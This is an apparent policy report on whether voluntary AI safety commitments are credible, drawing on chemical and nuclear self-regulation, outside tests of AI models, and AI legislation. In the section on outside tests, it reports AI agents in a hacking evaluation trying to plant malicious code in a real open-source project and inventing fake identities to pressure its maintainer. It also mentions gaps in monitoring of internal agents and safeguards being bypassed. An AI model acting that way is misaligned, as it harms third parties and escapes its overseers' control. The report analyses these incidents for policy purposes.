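American chemical companies tried something close to the easy pledge with a programme called Responsible Care. They set it up after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association adopted the programme in October 1989 and required all its members to take part.

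Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste, for example, but let it decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and nobody outside the company had to check those assessments.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the programme worked. This was possible because federal law made factories report their toxic chemical releases, whether or not the owner belonged to the association. The study covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those they would expect from a factory of the same size in the same industry.

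Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. Membership was therefore weak evidence of higher emissions, as in the third row of the table. A heavy polluter had good reasons to join, because it could learn from cleaner firms and, after an accident, cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this effect a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to tell members apart.

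In their main analysis, King and Lenox found that members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme had done harm. They were more confident that it had not sped up members' progress.

The comparison has other weaknesses. If members reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, it would have made them look dirtier than they were. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions also fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990. Non-members sped up while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme might have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it.

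Outside auditing is an obvious remedy. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed the features of effective programmes, including clear and impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.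 One possible explanation for both results is that the codes covered management practices, so a company could have every required procedure in place and still pollute as much as before. Similarly, an auditor hired under the 2026 accord could confirm that a company's controls work "as intended" even if its security has not improved.

The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, gives a more favorable account. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. But the headline figures do not compare members with other firms, the comparison that made King and Lenox's study useful.

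Nobody could repeat that study on AI developers today. American law does not require every developer to report a standard measure of how well it protects its model weights or how often its safeguards fail, so researchers cannot compare companies that join a scheme with those that don't.

### When companies follow through

Companies sometimes keep promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, which limits what self-regulation can do for the companies that most need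 to improve.

Close inspection and explicit threats therefore had opposite effects, although both are forms of government pressure. If AI companies behave like those facilities, the promises Anthropic made under threat in June 2026 to get its models back online are less likely to last than the same promises made freely. But Anthropic was already cooperating with government testers before the threat, so its case is an imperfect example.

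Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be a useful tool but cannot replace enforcement that deters companies from breaking the law.

### Peer reviews in nuclear power

The American nuclear industry is the most encouraging case. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that run nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experts, including staff borrowed from other power companies, to review every plant about every two years. The plant company's chief executive personally receives the findings.

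Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, presented the results to a presidential commission in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In the 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, but by 2010 the average reactor had none. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Reactors were producing about 91% of their maximum output, up from 63%, so the reforms probably helped the companies' profits too.

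These figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. They come from the organisation that wanted credit for it, and there is no comparison group because every operator took part. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also inspecting the same plants throughout.

INPO has more ways to influence a company than Responsible Care had. It grades each plant and shares the grade privately with the other companies' chief executives. The industry's insurer considers the grade when setting the plant's premium. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems.

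In the 1980s, INPO reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox cite a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company that ignored INPO risked facing an agency that could close its plant.

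Nuclear companies also had an unusually strong reason to police one another. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to free-ride. Nuclear companies found that temptation easier to resist because the industry had only a few dozen owners, they competed little with one another, and the public was already frightened of reactors. Frontier AI also has few large developers, but they compete fiercely, and in the United States they do not need a licence to operate.

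INPO does not publish its grades, so they do little to help the public judge a company's claims, but they matter to insurers and regulators, who can act on them. The US government's test results for AI models are now largely secret too, but no insurer is known to use them, and companies do not need an agency's approval to release a model. William Reilly, who co-chaired the 2010 commission, praised INPO's work as a complement to government regulation, "not a substitute for" it.

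### How AI companies' claims held up in outside tests

Outsiders do not have to rely on a company's signature if they can test its claims. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave them a good opportunity to do so. The company claimed a large improvement in the model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them, and considered the model too dangerous for general release. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, since calling a model dangerously capable is also good advertising.

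UK AISI's tests supported much of the claim. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

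UK AISI also said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment.

After that failure, a newer version of Mythos became the first model to clear all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An outside test applies only to the version tested, which is a problem for any company or critic who cites an old result.

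In June, the research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence and judged Anthropic's two claims separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The claim about exploits therefore held up well.

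The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 average, soon after some of those organisations got the model. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too. Its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

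Epoch AI's review was not fully independent of the companies, because several of the benchmark scores came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own publications. UK AISI's contribution was valuable partly because its staff ran the tests themselves, which required Anthropic to give them access to a model that was not on general release. This kind of cooperation with a voluntary scheme makes a company's claims more believable. However, the useful evidence was the published result. A company that gave testers access but kept their findings secret would give the public little reason to trust it.

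The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with American models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's own figures, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The estimates differed largely because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

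A developer can train a model on public test questions, or publish only the results that look good. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. These precautions make the result harder to dismiss, even though an American agency has an obvious interest in finding that a Chinese rival is behind.

DeepSeek had not joined any voluntary program, but CAISI could run its model without permission because the weights were public. A company that keeps its weights private can avoid this kind of correction by refusing access, so its agreement to testing is more meaningful.

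Both examples concern what a model can do, and claims about safeguards are harder to confirm. A model proves it can break into a test network by doing so once, but if testers fail to get past a safeguard, someone else may still succeed. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, despite the long testing beforehand.

Outside testing can also reveal behaviour that nobody set out to measure. In July 2026, during UK AISI's hacking tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 test runs and knew of no resulting harm, according to the incident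 report quoted by Willison (2026).

The models had their safety filters off, so customers would not necessarily see the same behaviour. The institute disclosed the incident even though it was partly an embarrassing failure of its own containment. That gives some reason to trust the institute when it reports good news about a model.

Claims about a company's internal controls are the hardest to check from outside. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally.

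### When a company rewrites its own rules

A company that promises to follow its safety framework can usually change the framework. Several developers changed theirs in 2025 and 2026 and gave reasons.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any such adjustment. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that its other policies dealt with that risk.

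Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025, a few days before it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model released under its stricter security standard. It excluded some sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to withstand. Anthropic called this a clarification, but critics had reason to be suspicious, because a company that expects to meet a standard has no need to narrow it just before it applies.

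Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause if a model's dangers exceeded its safeguards, but the new one made a pause depend partly on what competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals.

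Some changes added protections. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers.

The argument about competitors is serious. A company that stops while its rivals continue takes the whole loss, and the public may gain little. But a conditional promise is much harder for outsiders to rely on. A customer could once ask whether Anthropic's safeguards were ready for its new model. Now the customer also has to know how far ahead Anthropic's rivals are and how Anthropic has judged those rivals' safeguards.

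The timing of a change to a safety commitment can help outsiders judge it. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. If it relaxes that threshold two years before any of its models comes close, it may have learned something about the science. Outsiders should suspect that the launch date mattered more than the science if the change comes in the week a new model crosses the threshold.

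None of the American schemes stops a company from making either change, so a signature is weak evidence that the company will keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive.

### What a false safety statement can cost

In discussing how companies report their environmental records, Johnston says that companies have an incentive to exaggerate good news and hide bad news, so customers may want someone independent to check. But customers also need a reason to believe the independent certificate, which for Johnston leads inevitably to the question of legal liability for false statements.

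Liability can make a claim more believable because it costs dishonest companies more than honest ones. Suppose a careless company would gain $10 million by falsely claiming that it tests its defences against theft every month, but a court would make it pay $100 million if the truth came out. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the company still gains by lying. At 20%, the expected penalty rises to $20 million, and the company does better not to make the claim. A company that does run the tests can make the same claim at little risk.

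Outsiders rarely see the evidence for companies' claims about internal security, so most false claims are unlikely to be discovered. Liability also encourages companies to make vague statements, such as "we may test our defences", that a court could not find false. The safety frameworks are full of such language.

The FTC can act against deceptive business conduct even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone, and it has done so over claims about AI. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners could detect weapons in schools. Evolv settled, agreeing not to make unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and the larger penalties apply if the company later breaks an order.

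Securities law protects investors from false or misleading statements. The main federal anti-fraud rule applies if the statement would matter to a reasonable investor and the company made it knowingly or recklessly in connection with the sale of shares. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it, which would be hard for many safety promises. An investor might care a great deal about whether a rival could steal a company's best model, but much less about whether the company had shared threat reports with competitors.

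The closest precedent concerns ordinary cybersecurity. SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers breached, had published a security statement on its website in which it claimed, among other things, to follow NIST's cybersecurity framework. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company in 2023. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about that statement continue, citing allegations of poor password practices and weak access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud.

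An AI developer that publicly claims to follow a government standard could face a similar argument. The risk grows when the developer sells shares to the public, because investors can then sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. Companies protect themselves by warning of the dangers in those documents, as Anthropic did in its leaked prospectus.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

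In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have penalised any of the eight companies for a false statement about frontier AI safety.

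## How do voluntary schemes shape later law?

Voluntary schemes have influenced AI law mainly by giving legislators something to copy. California and New York have turned parts of the companies' earlier promises into legal duties, and members of Congress want to do the same with outside audits and testing before release. Politicians have also pointed to the promises as a reason not to legislate yet, though there is less evidence that this delayed any particular law. In a few cases, legislators have let companies meet a legal duty by following a federal scheme, or proposed legal protection for companies that cooperate through one.

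### How promises became state law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. In its findings, legislators noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law made these frameworks compulsory for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

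New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act three months later, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

| Subject | Earlier promise | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one with risk thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | Publish one with risk thresholds, and follow it | Much the same |
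| Model weights | Invest in protecting unreleased weights (White House, 2023) | Set out the protections in the framework, and follow them | Much the same |
| Reports on new models | Publish them, with no deadline (White House, 2023) | Publish them by the time of deployment | Much the same |
| Outside testers | Have outside experts attack the model (White House, 2023) | Explain how outsiders are used | Much the same |
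| Incidents | Work towards sharing information (White House, 2023) | Tell the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Tell the state within 72 hours |

The deadlines are the clearest improvement. Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, but there was no stated deadline for it to miss. SB 53 requires a report when a developer makes a model available to others, unless they get access mainly to develop or evaluate it. A preview that anyone can use would probably trigger this requirement.

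However, both states left the most important choice to the companies. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but, unlike the Seoul commitments, does not directly forbid releasing a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. The protection therefore depends on what the company wrote in its framework.

A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises in its framework to hold back any model that could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, and another promises only to "consider appropriate steps". If both release a model that gives such help, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

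Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban. In both states, the duties that became law were close to what leading companies had already promised to do.

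### The bill blocked on the day of the accord

On 29 September 2026, a few hours before the White House released the 2026 accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring government review of frontier models. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

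The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

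Warner had started closer to the administration's voluntary framework. His July bill combined compulsory testing with voluntary incident reports, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) reported that the bill would have required developers to give the NSA their model weights at least 21 days before release or pay fines of at least $100,000 a day. The June 2026 order also relied on the NSA. Ten weeks later, Warner had moved early access to the Commerce Department, more than doubled the notice period and made incident reports compulsory.

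The Senate was stuck before anyone signed the accord, so the timing is weak evidence that the accord caused the bill's failure. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and his Democratic negotiating partner, Amy Klobuchar, expected no committee action before the November election. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had found little consensus, with Trump still opposed to regulation. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

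Cruz reportedly thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, and was working on his own bill. His reported reasons did not include the accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block models. Cruz may therefore have been protecting his own version of a law as much as the voluntary approach.

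There is better evidence that the accord influenced House Speaker Mike Johnson. After lunch with Trump and the executives, Johnson resisted calls for regulation and praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal controls and layers of review, treating it as an alternative to a law. He promised that lawmakers would keep deliberating but did not commit to any bill. However, he had not brought an AI bill to the floor before the accord either, so it may only have given him a better reason to wait.

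Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued that companies preparing to go public could not be trusted to regulate themselves when doing so would hurt their share price. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had made a similar case to Senate leaders on 16 September, writing that the voluntary agreements were progress but "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

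The accord did not end the pressure for a law. By early December, members of Congress had put forward two new proposals and strengthened a third, all tougher than the accord. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that technology executives were publicly asking for regulation in September 2026, which counts somewhat against the theory that companies volunteer to forestall a law. But a company can want a law and still prefer to delay a version it dislikes.

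### When joining counts as compliance

California's SB 53 allows developers to meet the state's incident-reporting requirement by following federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and it breaks California law if it fails to follow them.

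Federal law doesn't require companies to follow guidance documents, but a guidance document approved by California can become binding on a company that chooses to follow it. Suppose CAISI published guidance asking developers to report incidents within five days, and California approved it. A developer that chose to follow this guidance instead of the state's ordinary 15-day deadline would be in breach if it reported on the eighth day.

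This is much stricter than the relief OpenAI requested from California in August 2025, when it wanted a signature alone to be enough.

A July 2026 federal bill from Senator Adam Schiff and his co-sponsors would help members of existing schemes in another way. It would cover companies that coordinate to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model to reduce security risks, provided they give written notice first. According to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the bill would apply to agreements made through CAISI, the NSA's AI Security Center or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The sponsors modelled it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Companies already in those groups would have an existing way to cooperate, but they would not be exempt from any safety duty.

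The three proposals before Congress in December do not appear to exempt companies that have a CAISI agreement or have signed the accord. These companies might still find it easier to comply. A company that has hired an auditor by 31 December will have some practice in opening its records to outsiders. But a federal regulator could decide that the auditor was not independent enough and make the company start again.

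### What companies asked lawmakers for

OpenAI's requests have changed with the political climate. In May 2023, two months before the company signed the White House commitments, Sam Altman urged a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. Two years later, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

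In June 2026 OpenAI moved back towards compulsory rules. Its paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published the same day as that month's executive order, proposed mandatory evaluations by a civilian body. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the company wanted CAISI to do the job the order gave to the NSA. Altman nevertheless wrote on X that "the new EO gets the balance right".

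A company can accept compulsory testing and still oppose needing permission to release a model without contradicting itself, but OpenAI clearly did change its mind about licensing between 2023 and 2025. Chris Lehane praised CAISI's "sophisticated testing" and mentioned its close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's experience was a good reason for OpenAI to prefer it as a regulator, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest in choosing a tester that already knew its staff and methods.

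Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. The company preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It argued that the bill would make existing good practice compulsory, and that without the bill, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

Anthropic's private proposal to Congress was less demanding than safety groups had hoped. Politico published the bill on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

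The requirement to go to court makes more sense after the Fable 5 order, because a judge would provide a check that export controls lacked. But a court case takes time, and a company could have a dangerous model on the market while the government gathered proof.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that responds directly to their statement. It would require CAISI to monitor how well AI systems can develop their successors.

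### Meta, Google, Microsoft and election money

In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also called for the government to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Google preferred to leave regulation mostly to agencies that already oversee particular industries, with technical help from NIST. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier AI.

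xAI has gone to court over a state law. It sued over Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, according to Pillsbury (2026).

Meta has spent heavily on elections. In 2025 it set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, and in February 2026 the New York Times reported that it was preparing to spend $65 million. Seven months later, Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord. Voluntary rules and sympathetic legislators would both reduce the risk of a law Meta dislikes.

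Some of the election money came from people connected with other signatories. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, had personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These donations show what the donors wanted, but their effect on the text of any law is much harder to establish.

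### The proposals in Congress in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three main proposals. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft from early June. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the draft as requiring safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. The draft would also have written CAISI into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

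The July version shows how a voluntary practice can become law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would divide developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. The framework would cover the security of model weights and draw on widely accepted national, international and industry standards, which could bring voluntary standards into the law.

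The largest developers would also hire an "independent verification organisation", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether the company's protections were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would address the weakness of SB 53, which holds companies only to their own rules. The verifier could find a company's framework inadequate even if an auditor found that the company had followed every step in it.

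If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could obtain a hearing and court review. The July version would also have made this the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. That would have protected developers from a repeat of the Fable 5 order, at least where the government's reason was an imminent catastrophe.

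In return for these duties, the bill would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency, audits or incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this clause at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. None had become law by early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

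| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government could block | Models it finds dangerous | Any advanced model that has not received approval | Models that fail its standards or seem unacceptably dangerous |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before release | Yes |
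| What it takes from voluntary practice | Published frameworks and outside audits | Review before release | Frameworks, incident reports and government testing |

Hashim and colleagues argue that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. Officials would have clear legal power to restrict a release, as they did informally with GPT-5.6, and developers would know that they needed approval. The industry therefore had reason to fear that voluntary reviews would become mandatory, although the bill came from a Democratic senator rather than the administration that runs the reviews.

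In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the suggestion of voluntarily placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation should require them at every company.

The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from what companies have volunteered. Government staff would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people or organisations. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research and limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. No company accepted anything like that limit in the accord.

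Rep. Sara Jacobs presented the proposal as a response to self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself," she said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), pointing to models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy, the only Republican of the three lawmakers, described the bill more gently, as clear rules with "an outside set of eyes".

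Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it would take 18 months to come into effect, so a law signed in January 2027 would mostly apply from July 2028. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but until the rest took effect, companies' voluntary promises and state laws would govern most of their everyday safety work.

### Do regulators learn from companies, or do companies set the terms?

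Supporters can argue that voluntary schemes let governments find out what works before making it compulsory. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers, arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, likes the FRONTIER Act because it avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law, so the rules can change as the technology does. A detailed testing law written in 2023 would probably have missed the autonomous break-ins of 2026.

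Voluntary schemes can inform later law as much through their failures as through their successes. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro showed why a duty to publish needs a deadline, which SB 53 includes. Vague safety frameworks showed why someone other than the company should judge whether they are adequate, as the July FRONTIER Act provided.

The opposing view is that companies use voluntary schemes to decide what a reasonable law looks like. Senator Thom Tillis gave this view some unintended support on the day of the accord, when he suggested that lawmakers start by working out which "self-imposed regs" companies "think they can operate within". A legislature that starts there is unlikely to consider a rule that companies would refuse, such as a limit on how fast their models improve. De Mooy worried that the White House's informal reviews would "harden into the permanent structure" of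 AI governance without the public having a say.

The laws in force fit this second view better. In California and New York, legislators dropped duties that would have gone well beyond company practice and kept those that resembled it. The December proposals are evidence against this view, since they include duties that no company had volunteered for and would leave stronger state laws in place. But they are only proposals, and Congress may remove their toughest parts, as the states did. Even that would not settle whether companies had shaped the law, because modest bills generally pass more easily anyway.

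The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when a voluntary measure fails. Suppose the audits promised in the accord show that the six companies' internal standards vary widely. A legislature that had learned from this would set a common minimum. If Congress instead required audits but let each company keep writing its own standards, the companies would probably have set the terms. Researchers could also test the two views by comparing drafts of bills from before and after company lobbying, and checking whether each change followed a test result or only a complaint.

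Both tests need evidence that may stay private, including the audit reports and CAISI's evaluations. A legislator who wants to know whether 30 days is long enough to examine a model has to ask the officials who evaluated the models or the companies that submitted them, and the answer will affect those companies.

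## How can a voluntary promise be made checkable?

A voluntary promise is checkable if its wording makes clear what would count as breaking it and someone outside the company has enough access to find out whether the company has broken it. Most promises AI companies have made to governments fail at least one of these tests. Better wording is easy to write, but access is harder to arrange because the outsider has to see secret material and companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. A field experiment in India found that auditors became much more honest when the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them.

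### Three recommendations

After scoring the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended three changes for future ones. Governments should write promises that name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They should fit each promise to the company's business or its place in the AI supply chain. They should also make public verification possible, for instance by having companies report after six months what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

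Wang and colleagues had seen how companies used the loose wording of their promises. Meta cited the material it publishes about its models as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments, although public reporting was a separate promise. Salesforce cited its bounty programme for security flaws without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic provided a more helpful web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. The researchers praised the page but did not accept it as proof that the company had done enough.

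Voluntary promises have been tailored to individual companies before. In 2024 the White House obtained commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, and Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms.

### What the promise on model weights left open

The 2023 promise to invest in protecting unreleased model weights is a good test of these recommendations, because companies published less evidence about it than about any other. Its vaguest terms are "robust", which describes the programme against insider threats, and "appropriately secure", which describes where the company keeps the weights.

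That wording doesn't specify what kind of thief the company must guard against. A locked server room might stop a burglar but not a foreign intelligence service, and a company that had prepared only for burglars could still say it had kept its promise.

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a company could probably stop (RAND, 2024). Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists.

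| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, attacks by an elite outside team |
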